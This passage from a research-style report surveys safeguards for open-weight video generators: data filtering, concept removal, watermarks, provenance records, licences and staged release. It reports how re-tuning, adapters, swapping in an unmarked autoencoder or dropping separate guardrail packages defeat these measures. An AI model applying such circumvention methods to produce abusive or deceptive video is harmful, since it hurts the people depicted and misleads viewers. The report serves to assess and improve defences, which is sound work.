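| None unsafe, then fine-tuned on harmless pictures | 25.3% |

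Filtering clearly helped, especially with nudity and other sexual content. It made no consistent difference to hate or self-harm, which depend more on the context of a scene. With harmless prompts, about 1% of the pictures from every version were unsafe, so filtering helped only when somebody was trying to get harmful content.

The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a training set of one million instead of 7.9 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A developer with billions of clips can therefore get most of the benefit of filtering without finding every harmful one, as long as the remaining share is very small.

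Even so, the model trained on no known unsafe pictures produced unsafe ones for about one prompt in six. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed are unlikely to explain this. By majority vote, three other classifiers labelled only 1% of the supposedly safe set unsafe, and the strictest filter lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by only three percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues think that the model makes unsafe pictures by combining elements it learned from safe ones. For example, it could learn what a knife, an angry face and red liquid look like from three harmless photographs, then put them together in a violent picture.

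In the last row of the table, harmless fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate by 8.7 points, even though the model had been trained on hardly any unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the model more capable and realistic in general. The same effect may account for some of the nudity or violence that returned in the earlier experiments, where harmless re-tuning undid concept removal. It doesn't explain the return of removed celebrities, since a model can't generate a particular person's face from general skill.

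### Combining two harmless concepts

A model trained on pictures of zebras and pictures of skateboards can usually draw a zebra on a skateboard, even if its training set contained no such picture. It has learned what each word contributes to an image and can combine them. This ability is a large part of what makes generators useful, but it also means that a model may still produce harmful images after every harmful picture is removed from its training set.

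The most serious case is child sexual abuse material. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two without having seen any abuse. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human therefore advise developers to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, likewise replied to complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 that no critic could explain why a model should include both sexual content and images of children, according to The Decoder.

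Creţu and colleagues tested removing children from the training data. They trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. Filtering made the combination harder to produce, and the children in the pictures looked about seven years older on average. But a user who could only write prompts still needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which means at least a fifth of attempts succeeded.

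On the larger of their two datasets, nine attempts were enough. Creţu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size and expect filtering to do even less for models trained on billions of pictures. But they also estimate that pictures of children made up about 2.1% of the larger dataset after filtering, compared with 0.6% of the smaller one, and this higher share could explain the result instead. If the share matters more than the number, as Friedrich and colleagues found, a more accurate filter could still work at a large scale.

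Re-tuning removed nearly all of the remaining protection, and users then needed at most one more attempt than with the unfiltered model. When the researchers re-tuned models to depict a particular child, filtering made no significant difference. A child wearing glasses is an imperfect stand-in for abuse material, which involves much more than a face and an accessory and so may be harder for a model to produce.

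For a general video generator, leaving out sexual content seems better than leaving out children. It also helps protect adults, and film-makers need children in their scenes more often than explicit sex. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children partly because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". But in an open release, either safeguard lasts only until somebody trains the missing content back in.

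### Does ignorance survive long training?

The best evidence that leaving out harmful material can work better comes from language models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out texts related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, and about as well on other subjects.

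The researchers then trained the models on the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much training as safeguards added afterwards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of a subject.

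There are several reasons to doubt that a video generator would resist for as long. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents but poorly for general tendencies, such as toxic language. Nudity seems to fall between the two. A model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can learn a lot about skin, proportions and movement from swimmers and athletes.

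Training data for pornography also costs an attacker much less than data for biology, because pornography is plentiful and mostly free. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology material from WMDP, a wider collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. They estimate that good biology training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and think this may become a key obstacle. They also describe 10,000 steps as "not a very large amount", since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

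A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without any training. The filtered language models answered questions about the removed subject well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both re-tuned the model and supplied the text. In image-to-video generation, the opening picture may supply missing knowledge in the same way, because it shows the model what to animate.

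Creţu and colleagues ran a small image experiment that is closer to the video case. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared after the model's release, so the training data was as free of the character as perfect filtering would have made it. No prompt produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, one of the researchers judged that 87 of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, as requested.

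A cartoon cat is probably easier to learn than realistic human movement, and re-tuning a video model takes more computing time than re-tuning an image generator. Still, the experiment suggests that teaching an image generator a new subject is easy, while the language models needed a great deal of text to learn new biology. Filtering a video model's training data would probably protect well against people who only type prompts. It may also make a sexual adapter worse or more expensive to train, but it is unlikely to stop a competent hobbyist from making one.

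### What filtering costs

Filtering takes little computing power compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. Creţu and colleagues estimate that running their detector on about two billion pictures would take one processor ten years, or a thousand processors about four days. Video would take longer, because a harmful scene can appear anywhere in a clip.

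The larger problem is that the filter also removes harmless material. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI acknowledges that the 2.0 filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate. The company reported better anatomy and hands in 2.1, after it loosened the filter and trained the model further. Similarly, OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2 removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company relaxed its broad filters for DALL-E 3 and added narrower ones for the most explicit content, which left more training data and reduced the bias.

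Friedrich and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable loss of quality. This is probably because their main filter removed only 1.2% of the pictures, while Stability AI's strict threshold also removed many harmless pictures of people.

Their measures also average over many subjects, so they can miss damage to a few. Creţu and colleagues found little change in overall quality after removing pictures of children, but one filtered model had trouble generating playgrounds, and pictures of a "mother" showed older women. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others, because a model also learns from pictures of children about the things around them. Similarly, removing nudity from a video model's data could leave it with fewer examples of childbirth, even if the filter made no mistakes.

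## Which harms can concept removal not reach?

Concept removal and data filtering both work on what a video shows. Some harms depend instead on who appears in the video, whether that person agreed, and what the person posting it tells viewers. For example, a clip of a woman dancing in her kitchen is harmless if she made it for her friends, but an identical clip could harm her if a stranger generated it from her profile picture and sent it to her employer.

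### Removing a public figure

Removal can protect some people's likenesses, because a text-to-video model can depict a celebrity only if it has learned the face. Xie and colleagues tried to remove five public figures with CLEAR, their steering method, and with several rival methods. A face-recognition program scored how closely the generated faces matched the real ones, from around 0 for unrelated faces to 1 for a perfect match. The table gives average scores for the five people.

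| Method | Wan 2.2 (5B) | CogVideoX-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Negative prompt | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| SAFREE | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| T2VUnlearning | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| CLEAR | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| VideoEraser | no data | 0.11 |

(The paper prints 0.46 for the untreated CogVideoX, but its five individual scores average 0.44.)

On Wan, T2VUnlearning did about as well on average as CLEAR. That matters for an open release, because T2VUnlearning is the only method in the table that changes the weights. But it failed for one of the five people. Barack Obama's score fell from 0.66 to only 0.24, while the other four people's scores ended up near zero. Some scores were slightly negative, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that CLEAR steers the model away from the person, but chance variation around zero would also produce such scores.

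Xu and colleagues tested VideoEraser with a program that identifies celebrities in videos. On AnimateDiff, the program identified the right person in 60% of videos before removal and 5% after. VideoEraser changed only the face and kept the movement and background, so a fake video of a president falling down the stairs would instead show a stranger falling. The program also recognised other celebrities less often after removal, in 48% of videos instead of 63%.

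Removing a public figure from a text-to-video model can work, at least until someone fine-tunes the model again. In earlier experiments, image models could often generate removed celebrities again after being trained on other people's faces.

### People the model has never seen

Before concept removal, Wan scored only 0.15 for Angela Merkel, who led Germany for 16 years. If the model has hardly learned her face, it certainly hasn't learned the face of a typical classmate or colleague.

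Concept removal has nothing to remove when the model never learned a person's face. T2VUnlearning trains the model to reverse whatever a name adds to its prediction. The name of a hypothetical private person, Marta Lindqvist, would add little beyond "a woman, perhaps Swedish". Training against her name would make the model worse at generating Swedish women in general, without removing anything specific to Marta.

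Concept removal can't stop an image-to-video model from depicting a real person, because the model takes the person's face from the user's photograph and doesn't need to have learned it. A developer could prevent this only by making the model bad at keeping faces consistent, which would ruin it for film-makers.

A photograph doesn't show whether the woman in it has given her consent. A hosted service can at least ask customers to confirm that they have permission and close the accounts of those who lie, but nobody applies these checks to someone who runs the model at home.

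### Would removing nudity protect everyone?

Removing nudity from a model is a good defense against nonconsensual sexual videos of real people. A model that can't generate a naked body can't undress anyone, whatever photograph the user has, so the developer doesn't need a list of protected people or to know who consented. Removing nudity also blocks consensual uses, but many developers would accept that.

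The reply holds only while the concept stays removed, and evidence from image models suggests that re-tuning would bring it back. The removal tests on video also used only text prompts. If the opening picture is a fake nude made with another program, the video model only has to animate it, which may be much easier than generating it.

Even if fine-tuning removed nudity perfectly, a model could still generate sexually humiliating videos without it. The altered TikTok arrest clips, in which police officers seem to kiss and grope people in handcuffs, could pass a nudity detector. A fake video of Marta drunk at work contains nothing sexual. Removing nudity therefore addresses probably the most common serious abuse of private people's likenesses, but it doesn't give them control over how they are depicted.

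### Protecting the photograph instead

Some researchers have tried to protect the photograph rather than change the model. The owner adds a faint disturbance δ to a picture x before posting it, chosen to spoil any video made from it:

maximise D( G(x + δ), G(x) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

G is the video generator, and D measures how much the two videos differ. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) set ε at 16/255 in *IPV-Bench*, so each colour value could change by at most 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. They tested five protection methods on four generators, using 500 pictures.

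Two sets of unprotected videos also differ by chance, so a method counted as effective only if its effect exceeded that variation. Only four of the 20 combinations met this test, and the largest effect was 1.6 times the chance variation. Random noise of the same size passed on two generators, as many as the best protection method. Nothing had a measurable effect on Seedance, the one commercial service.

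The researchers then put protected pictures through three kinds of ordinary processing, such as JPEG compression. The Mist method lost its effect on Stable Video Diffusion each time. I2VGuard kept its effect on Wan all three times, a better result than the paper's abstract suggests. But a measurable change in the video doesn't necessarily protect Marta, who is still recognisable when slightly distorted.

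Newer methods may do better. *LETHE* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger protection from disrupting the internal signals through which the photograph influences later frames, though nobody else seems to have tested it yet. Such methods can't protect pictures that people have already posted. As *Anti-Prompt* (2026) points out, anyone can animate a posted picture repeatedly with different prompts.

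### Removing an action

Violence is often a movement rather than an object. In September 2026, *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* reported the first systematic attempt to remove movements such as kicking, stabbing and choking.

Liu and Zhang first looked for the part of Wan 2.1 that controls a given movement. When they blanked out the verb in the cross-attention layers, five of six movements became weaker. When they instead collapsed the signal that encodes frame order, nearly everything in the video stopped moving. They concluded that the verb was the better target.

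They then tried fine-tuning with an adapted version of ESD, the image method behind T2VUnlearning, and trained the cross-attention layers for 1,000 steps per movement. The training loss fell by about 97%, but only three of the six movements became weaker. A developer who checked only the loss would have wrongly concluded that the removal had worked.

Liu and Zhang suggest that guidance amplifies whatever the fine-tuning leaves behind. In a hypothetical case where 20% of the "kick" signal survives and the guidance scale is 5, guidance multiplies the remainder by 5, making it as strong as the full signal would be without guidance.

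Their own method, MUTE, subtracts the movement at each denoising step, before guidance can amplify it:

d = v(xₜ, t, c) − v(xₜ, t, c̃)

v′ = v(xₜ, t, c) − α·M ⊙ d

Here c̃ is the prompt with the verb's numbers replaced by an average over the whole prompt, so d estimates what the verb contributes. M is close to 1 where d is large, such as around a kicking leg, and close to 0 in the background. The strength α is 5. In one example, a man kicking a door becomes a man standing calmly in front of it.

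The next table shows how much each method lowered an automatic score for whether the movement appears in Wan 2.1's videos. The last column covers the five movements (kick, punch, slap, bite and tackle) on which Liu and Zhang also tried subtracting a random direction of the same size as d.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Average drop, 20 movements | Average drop, five movements |
|---|---|---|---|
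| MUTE | No | 1.24 | 1.84 |
| VideoEraser | No | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Random direction | No | no data | 1.19 |
| T2VUnlearning | Yes | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| ESD | Yes | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Negative prompt | No | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| UCE | Yes | 0.09 | −0.04 |

The random direction achieved nearly two-thirds of MUTE's drop and did almost as well as VideoEraser, so much of that drop may come from disturbing the video rather than from removing the movement. Human judgments are more encouraging. Seventeen volunteers compared MUTE with VideoEraser, and 58% of their votes favored MUTE for suppressing the movement, against 12% for VideoEraser. But the volunteers only chose between the two videos, so their votes don't measure how often the movement was gone.

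Results also varied a lot between movements. MUTE lowered the score for punching by 3.81, but the score for choking rose by 0.40. On CogVideoX-2B, the average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and scores rose for six of the 20 movements.

For an open release, the three methods that change the weights matter most, and they did poorly. MUTE steers the model without changing its weights, so users can switch it off. It also looks for particular verbs, so a prompt without any of them still produces the video as usual.

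Even perfect concept removal would have trouble with context. Removing kicking would also prevent the model from showing football, and removing stabbing would rule out many scenes from Shakespeare. Liu and Zhang mention research on context-sensitive removal, which tries to judge the intent behind a request. That may help with an openly violent prompt, but a user could request the same scene while pretending to be a film director.

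### A flood that never happened

Disinformation is the hardest case, because the video itself can contain nothing objectionable. Suppose someone asks an open model for phone footage of brown water pouring down a shopping street. They post the clip with the caption "Eastmere dam has burst", though Eastmere, a town invented for this example, has not flooded.

The same clip would be fine in a disaster film or a training course for rescue workers. The false part is the caption, which is never given to the model. The table covers each safeguard.

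| Safeguard | Effect on the Eastmere clip |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Works only if the developer removes floods, and the model may still combine water with streets |
| Concept removal | Works only if the developer removes floods, which would also block the disaster film |
| Immunisation | None, because the user doesn't need to re-tune the model |
| Generation-time steering | None, unless the operator steers away from all floods |
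| Prompt filter | None, because the prompt is harmless |
| Output filter | None, because the picture is harmless |
| Licence terms | May forbid deception, but the developer would have to find the user |
| Watermark | Can't prevent the clip, but may reveal that it is synthetic |
| Label on the post | Can warn viewers, if the platform knows |
| Provenance record | Can support genuine footage of a dry Eastmere |

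The real clips that portrayed Britain as a country in decline raise the same problem. If the fake clip instead showed Eastmere's mayor announcing an evacuation, removing the mayor from the model would help only if the model had learned the mayor's face and the user supplied no photograph.

The only safeguards that could still help act after generation. They are meant to let viewers know what they are watching, so their value depends on what viewers do with that information.

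### Do viewers discount a video they know is fake?

Labels help, but apparently less than one would hope. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), people watched a video in which an invented official admits taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

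In the second of three experiments, viewers who saw the fake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who first read that the video was a deepfake gave 0.62, and a control group, which could not hear the confession over background noise, gave −0.29. The warning removed a little under two-thirds of the video's effect. Even people who believed the warning tended to be influenced by the video.

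The remaining effect may be less worrying than it sounds. The average of 0.62 is below 1, the score for the mildest form of yes. The official was also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that viewers may have treated the confession as part of the story.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a follow-up with 1,250 people, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In their video, a fake witness claims she saw a politician drive away from a crash. Warned viewers believed in his guilt less than unwarned viewers did, but more than people who hadn't seen the video.

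The scoring probably exaggerates this difference. Written summaries made up half of the score, and a summary that mentioned the accusation but doubted it scored three points higher than one that left the politician out. People who hadn't seen the video had no accusation to mention, so their summaries couldn't gain points this way.

Warnings can also damage trust in genuine footage. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed a real confession after a general warning that deepfakes exist, the guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Labelling a particular fake carries less of this risk, but someone must first know that the video is fake. EU law now requires people who publish deepfakes to label them, but whoever posted the Eastmere clip is unlikely to comply.

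### Watermarks when the user controls the model

A watermark, a faint pattern that a program can read but viewers can't see, could identify the clip without the poster's cooperation. A developer can put one into the random noise that generation starts from, stamp it on the finished video, or train the model to produce it. The first two require extra software, which the user of an open model can leave out. So the model's owner has to train the mark into the weights before release, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains for language models.

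Huang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme*, fine-tuned only the last layers of the video autoencoder in Wan, Open-Sora and Stable Video Diffusion until every generated video carried the same signature. For Wan, the signature has 96 bits, and an unmarked video matches about 48 of them by chance. The detector requires at least 72 matching bits, which about one in two million unmarked videos would reach.

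The detector found the signature in every fresh clip from Wan, but in only 71% of single clips after a common form of video compression. Combining the evidence from 20 clips brought this back to 100%. That helps a company prove that someone copied its model, but a fact-checker who has only one flood video can't combine clips.

Changes that people make to run a model on cheaper hardware damaged few of the bits. At least 94% remained readable after Huang and colleagues stored Wan's weights at lower precision or deleted a fifth of them. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) found a similar result for an image model, with more than 98% of the bits correct at four-bit precision.

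Huang and colleagues didn't try re-tuning, which is a harder test. *OpenStamp* (2026) tried it on language models. All the watermarks it compared in Llama 2 weakened over 2,500 steps of further training on web text, although its own held up best. We don't know whether a video watermark would fade as fast.

A user could also avoid a watermark in Wan's autoencoder more simply, by swapping in the original, which is already public. Huang and colleagues left the rest of the model unchanged, so the original should still fit. The developer of a new model could prevent this by never publishing an unmarked autoencoder, but a determined user could still choose another generator. Trained-in watermarks are still worth having because many people who post fake clips will use a model without modifying it, but the lack of a watermark is not evidence that a video is real.

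A provenance record is a signed note, attached to a video file by a camera or editing program, of where the video came from and how it was edited. C2PA is the best-known standard for these records. The signature makes it hard to alter a record unnoticed, but anyone can delete the record, and an open generator on a home computer does not have to add one.

These records are therefore more useful for verifying genuine footage than for detecting fakes. A news agency could publish signed video of the intact Eastmere dam, and viewers could check its origin. The fake would have no record, like most real videos people take on their phones.

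## What do developers do before they release the weights?

Before publishing a model, a developer can filter the training data, remove a concept from the model or train in a watermark. After that, whoever downloads the model decides what to do with it. Most developers say little about what they did before release, so outsiders must rely on technical reports, licences and model cards, the short documents posted with a model on a download site.

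### Ten technical reports

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of the ten model families whose popularity they had measured, looking for four kinds of safeguard. They also checked whether each licence mentions non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

| What they looked for | Families that mention it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | 4 of 10 | Wan, CogVideoX, Cosmos, Mochi 1 |
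| Fine-tuning, concept removal or resistance to re-tuning | 1 of 10 | Cosmos |
| Safety testing | 1 of 10 | CogVideoX |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | None |
| NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 | Stable Video Diffusion, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, Cosmos |

Four of the ten developers mention data filtering, each in less than a paragraph. None of the ten reports testing how its model behaves after someone fine-tunes it. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten, and only the CogVideoX team replied. It said briefly that it had done some filtering and testing, but not how much.

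A developer that reports no safeguards may still have used some. The review covered only documents in English, and several of the developers are Chinese. Developers may also describe their safeguards outside the technical report. They also have a reason not to disclose them, since Kamachee and colleagues point out that a company that discloses more gives its critics more to criticize.

A developer's mention of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) doesn't prove much either. The licence for Stable Video Diffusion devotes at least a paragraph to NCII, yet users of the sexual Reddit forums mentioned that model most often.

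Two of the entries for Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models for robotics, look wrong. The table lists no safety testing for Cosmos, but Nvidia's report describes a large testing programme. The entry for fine-tuning and concept removal most likely refers to Nvidia's "guardrails", which are prompt and output filters. Kamachee and colleagues cite the same report elsewhere in their paper as an example of external filters. If the entry does refer to these filters, none of the ten developers reported any safety fine-tuning or concept removal.

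### Nvidia's guardrails

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes two stages of filtering. Before generation, a keyword filter reduces each word of the prompt to its dictionary form and rejects the prompt if any word is on a blocklist. Then Aegis, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, rejects prompts about violence, sex, weapons, child sexual abuse and several other subjects. Nvidia's *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, the documentation for a later Cosmos model, adds that another language model rewrites the prompt in more detail and steers it away from objectionable content.

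After generation, a classifier checks every frame and blocks the whole video if it flags any of them as unsafe. This catches content that appears only briefly, but it causes more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a thousand, independently of the others, it would block about 10% of harmless 100-frame clips. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike.

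Finally, Nvidia uses a filter that pixelates every face larger than 20 by 20 pixels. Unlike concept removal, this protects private people as well as celebrities. Such a crude measure works for Nvidia because faces matter little in most robotics footage, but it would make a model useless to film-makers.

Nvidia's red team, a group that deliberately tries to make the system fail, had tested more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos by the time of the report. Trained annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 for several kinds of harm and marked where the unsafe content began and ended. Nvidia divides the tests into four types:

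- plainly unsafe prompts, of the kind an unskilled user would type
- adversarial prompts modelled on published attacks
- prompts that become unsafe when the language model rewrites them
- harmless prompts that yield unsafe videos by accident

This is a sensible range, but neither document gives a failure rate. With 10,000 pairs, Nvidia could have estimated an overall rate to within about one percentage point.

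Very little of this system still applies after users download the model. Nvidia supplies the guardrail as a separate model, so users can run the generator without it. On its own servers, Nvidia can also verify customers' identities, monitor what they do, limit the number of requests and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. It acknowledges that it can see less of what users do and has fewer ways to enforce its policies when they run the model themselves.

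The licence still formally applies after a download. Under the terms for these earlier Cosmos models, Nvidia withdraws the rights of anyone who disables a guardrail without replacing it with a similar one, though it can enforce this only if it finds out.

### The releases of 2026

Nvidia released Cosmos 3 on 31 May 2026. Its model card, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes filtering the training data for NCII and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), among other things. One filter computes a short fingerprint from each file and checks it against databases of known abuse imagery. This finds only material that somebody has already reported, so Nvidia also used classifiers, keyword searches and some human review.

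The card gives no thresholds or error rates for these filters. YouTube's ban on pornography may have helped as much as the filtering, since about 340 million of the roughly 348 million video clips came from YouTube.

The technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), covers the subject much more briefly. Its filtering section mentions discarding images tagged as not safe for work, along with collages and watermarked pictures. For video, it describes filters for picture quality and technical defects. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed only technical reports, an approach that would have missed most of what Nvidia disclosed.

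The rest of Nvidia's approach has changed little. Nvidia mentions red-team testing in one sentence and gives no results. The guardrail is still a separate package, although Nvidia's example code switches it on. The card describes no safety fine-tuning or concept removal, and it makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model.

Three days before the release, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future Cosmos models. This licence is looser than the previous one and drops the clause about disabling guardrails. Users may do anything with the model as long as they pass on the licence text and notices, and they lose their rights only if they sue somebody over patents or copyright in it.

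In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) asks the Open Source Initiative to recognise OpenMDW-1.1 as an open-source licence. The Initiative's definition of open source does not allow licences to discriminate against any field of use, so a ban on making sexual deepfakes would probably violate it. A developer may therefore have to choose between the open-source label and a licence that forbids abuse.

#### LTX-2.5

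Lightricks built LTX-2.5 for film production, so the model has to generate convincing people. The model card describes no safety training or testing. The closest it comes is a one-line warning that the model may generate inappropriate or offensive content.

DataNorth's *LTX releases LTX-2.5* reports that the release includes a raw pretrained checkpoint, a copy of the model from before the later stages of training. Studios want this because it is easier to adapt. But developers normally do safety fine-tuning in those later stages, so anyone who started from the raw checkpoint would have a model without it.

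Lightricks also found that the large majority of adapters trained for LTX-2.3 work on LTX-2.5 without changes. Those presumably include adapters for generating sexual content. If so, people could have made sexual videos with LTX-2.5 on the day of its release, without training a new adapter.

Lightricks relies more on its licence. The *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026) bars users from impersonating people without their consent, exploiting minors, disabling safety features or publishing generated content without disclosing that a machine made it. It also requires them to pass these restrictions on with any modified version. The agreement dates from January, and the terms for LTX-2.5 may differ in detail.

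#### MiniMax H3 and Pika-H3-Flex

MiniMax published H3 under its own community licence, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026). People in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States need separate permission to use the weights, but they can use MiniMax's hosted version freely.

MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!* attributes the American exclusion to a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios and the other three to changing rules on AI video. The company says it can enforce content controls on its own servers, including protection against misuse involving minors, but that this becomes much harder once people have the weights. This suggests that H3's main safeguards are on the server, not in the model.

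MiniMax promises to license applicants from the excluded territories who commit to suitable safeguards. But a user who appeared to be answering for the company told one applicant that they would get access automatically by applying. Another commenter, who had made an uncensored version of an older Lightricks model, asked whether the rules would allow the same with H3.

Pika-H3-Flex is a further-trained version of H3. A short gen-ai.news story covers its speed, sound and creative controls and mentions no safety measures, though a story that short could easily leave them out.

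| Model | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos before version 3 | NVIDIA Open Model License | Users must keep the guardrail or a similar one |
| Cosmos 3 | OpenMDW-1.1 | None |
| LTX-2 | LTX-2 Community License | No deepfakes without consent, no harm to minors, no disabling of safety features |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax H3 Community License | Separate permission needed in four territories |
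| MAGI-2 Preview | Apache 2.0 | None |

Developers' practices have therefore changed less than their models. Nvidia discloses more about its data than it used to, and MiniMax acknowledges what it can't control. But there is still no sign that any of these developers removed a concept from the weights or tested what happens after re-tuning.

### What a useful test would measure

Nvidia's red team tested a system with its filters on. That is the right test for a hosted service, but an open release also reaches people who run the model without filters, people who load an adapter made by someone else, and people who train the model further themselves. The table lists a suggested test for each group.

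| User | What to test | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a hosted service | The whole service, with ordinary and adversarial prompts | Attack success rate, and the share of harmless requests blocked |
| Runs the model without filters | The weights alone, with prompts, learned inputs and photographs | Share of videos with at least one unsafe frame, and the chance of success after many attempts |
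| Loads another person's adapter | Lawful adapters made for the previous version | The same measures, at several adapter strengths |
| Trains | Training on harmless and on sexual footage, with varied settings | How much of the removed content returns, and at what cost |

Photographs matter most in the second test because published tests of concept removal in video have used only text prompts. The developer could use photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. The third test takes the least compute because it needs no training, and Lightricks must have done something similar to learn that most old adapters still work.

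For the fourth test, the developer needs a measure that accounts for how well the safeguard worked in the first place. One option is the share of the removed content that returns:

recovery after k steps = (Nₖ − N₀) / (N − N₀)

Here N is the nudity rate of the untreated model, N₀ is the rate just after removal, and Nₖ is the rate after k steps of re-tuning. A result of 0% means the safeguard held completely, and 100% means it is gone.

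In image experiments by Li, Gu and colleagues, the untreated model had a rate of 36.0%. ESD lowered this to 6.8%, but 200 steps of harmless training on DiffusionDB raised it to 22.1%, reversing 52% of the reduction. With ResAlign, the rate rose from 0.1% to 6.9%, reversing 19% of the reduction. A video developer could publish the percentage reversed after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps of several kinds of training.

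Such tests would not be expensive for a company that trains video models. If re-tuning took an average of two hours per run, as it did when removing nudity from HunyuanVideo, fifty runs would need only 100 processor-hours, plus the time to generate and check the videos. Independent researchers could also run such tests, as Tae, Zhang and colleagues did for the image generator FLUX.

The developer should also compare the re-tuned model with models people can already download, such as Wan. If the re-tuned model makes better sexual videos than Wan for the same effort, releasing the weights makes abuse easier, however safe the model was before re-tuning. If its videos are worse, even an imperfect safeguard may be good enough.

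Testing for CSAM is harder, because in most countries a developer can't lawfully try to produce it. Tests with harmless stand-ins, such as the child wearing glasses in Creţu and colleagues' experiments, give only a rough idea of the risk.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages and learn from users before giving up control of it. Kamachee and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with hosted access, continues with a fine-tuning service and ends with open weights.

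With hosted access, the developer sees what people ask for and which harmful requests get through, and can then fix the problem for everyone at once. This stage requires servers, monitoring and people to review doubtful cases.

In a fine-tuning service, customers upload their own clips, and the developer trains the model on them and keeps the result on its own servers. The developer can screen the clips for abuse imagery and measure how much ordinary fine-tuning, such as a studio training on footage of its actors, weakens the safeguards. Those measurements would be especially useful for immunisation, which has worked best when the simulated training resembled what users later did.

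Somebody who plans to make illegal material will probably wait for the download rather than use a server that keeps records. Both stages of a staged release therefore help developers find accidents and careless misuse more than they help them predict what determined abusers will do.

Kamachee and colleagues mention a further stage, in which the developer publishes some layers of the network and runs the others on its own servers. This seems impractical for video. The larger version of Wan represents a five-second clip internally as about 33,000 patches of 5,120 numbers each, or 335 MB at two bytes per number. With 40 denoising steps and two runs of the network per step, the user's computer and the server would have to exchange about 27 GB for one clip.

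Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that even the simpler stages are a burden on small developers. A university group may have neither the servers to host a video model nor the staff to moderate it. If every open release had to go through these stages, large companies might make nearly all of them. A small group could instead let a few outside researchers test the weights first, which costs much less, but it would have to trust them not to leak the file.

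Large developers don't have that excuse, but few seem to release in stages. DataNorth reports that Lightricks released LTX-2.5 in three forms on the same day. MiniMax considered holding back H3's weights until the law was clearer, but decided the wait could be too long. Sand.ai launched the full MAGI-2 before opening its weights, which is the right order, although it's unclear whether the company is using the interval to work on safety.

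The order matters because a developer can release a hosted model's weights later, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Nvidia set 15 November 2026 as the date for retiring its hosted version of one Cosmos model, but copies on other people's computers will keep working. Lightricks reserves the right to restrict use of LTX-2 remotely and requires anyone who breaks the licence to delete their copies, but it has no practical way to enforce either on an offline computer.

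Publishing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem, because people can keep using the old one. Something similar happened with LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, 21 months after its release in March 2022. A cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and Kamachee and colleagues note that people still commonly use some of them.

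## What have model hosts and the law achieved?

A developer can't recall a published model, but others can make it harder to find or riskier to misuse. Hosts such as CivitAI and Hugging Face can delete model files. Lawmakers can punish people who share abusive videos, ban tools made for abuse, and place duties on developers. So far the hosts have acted mostly under outside pressure, and the strictest laws are too new to judge.

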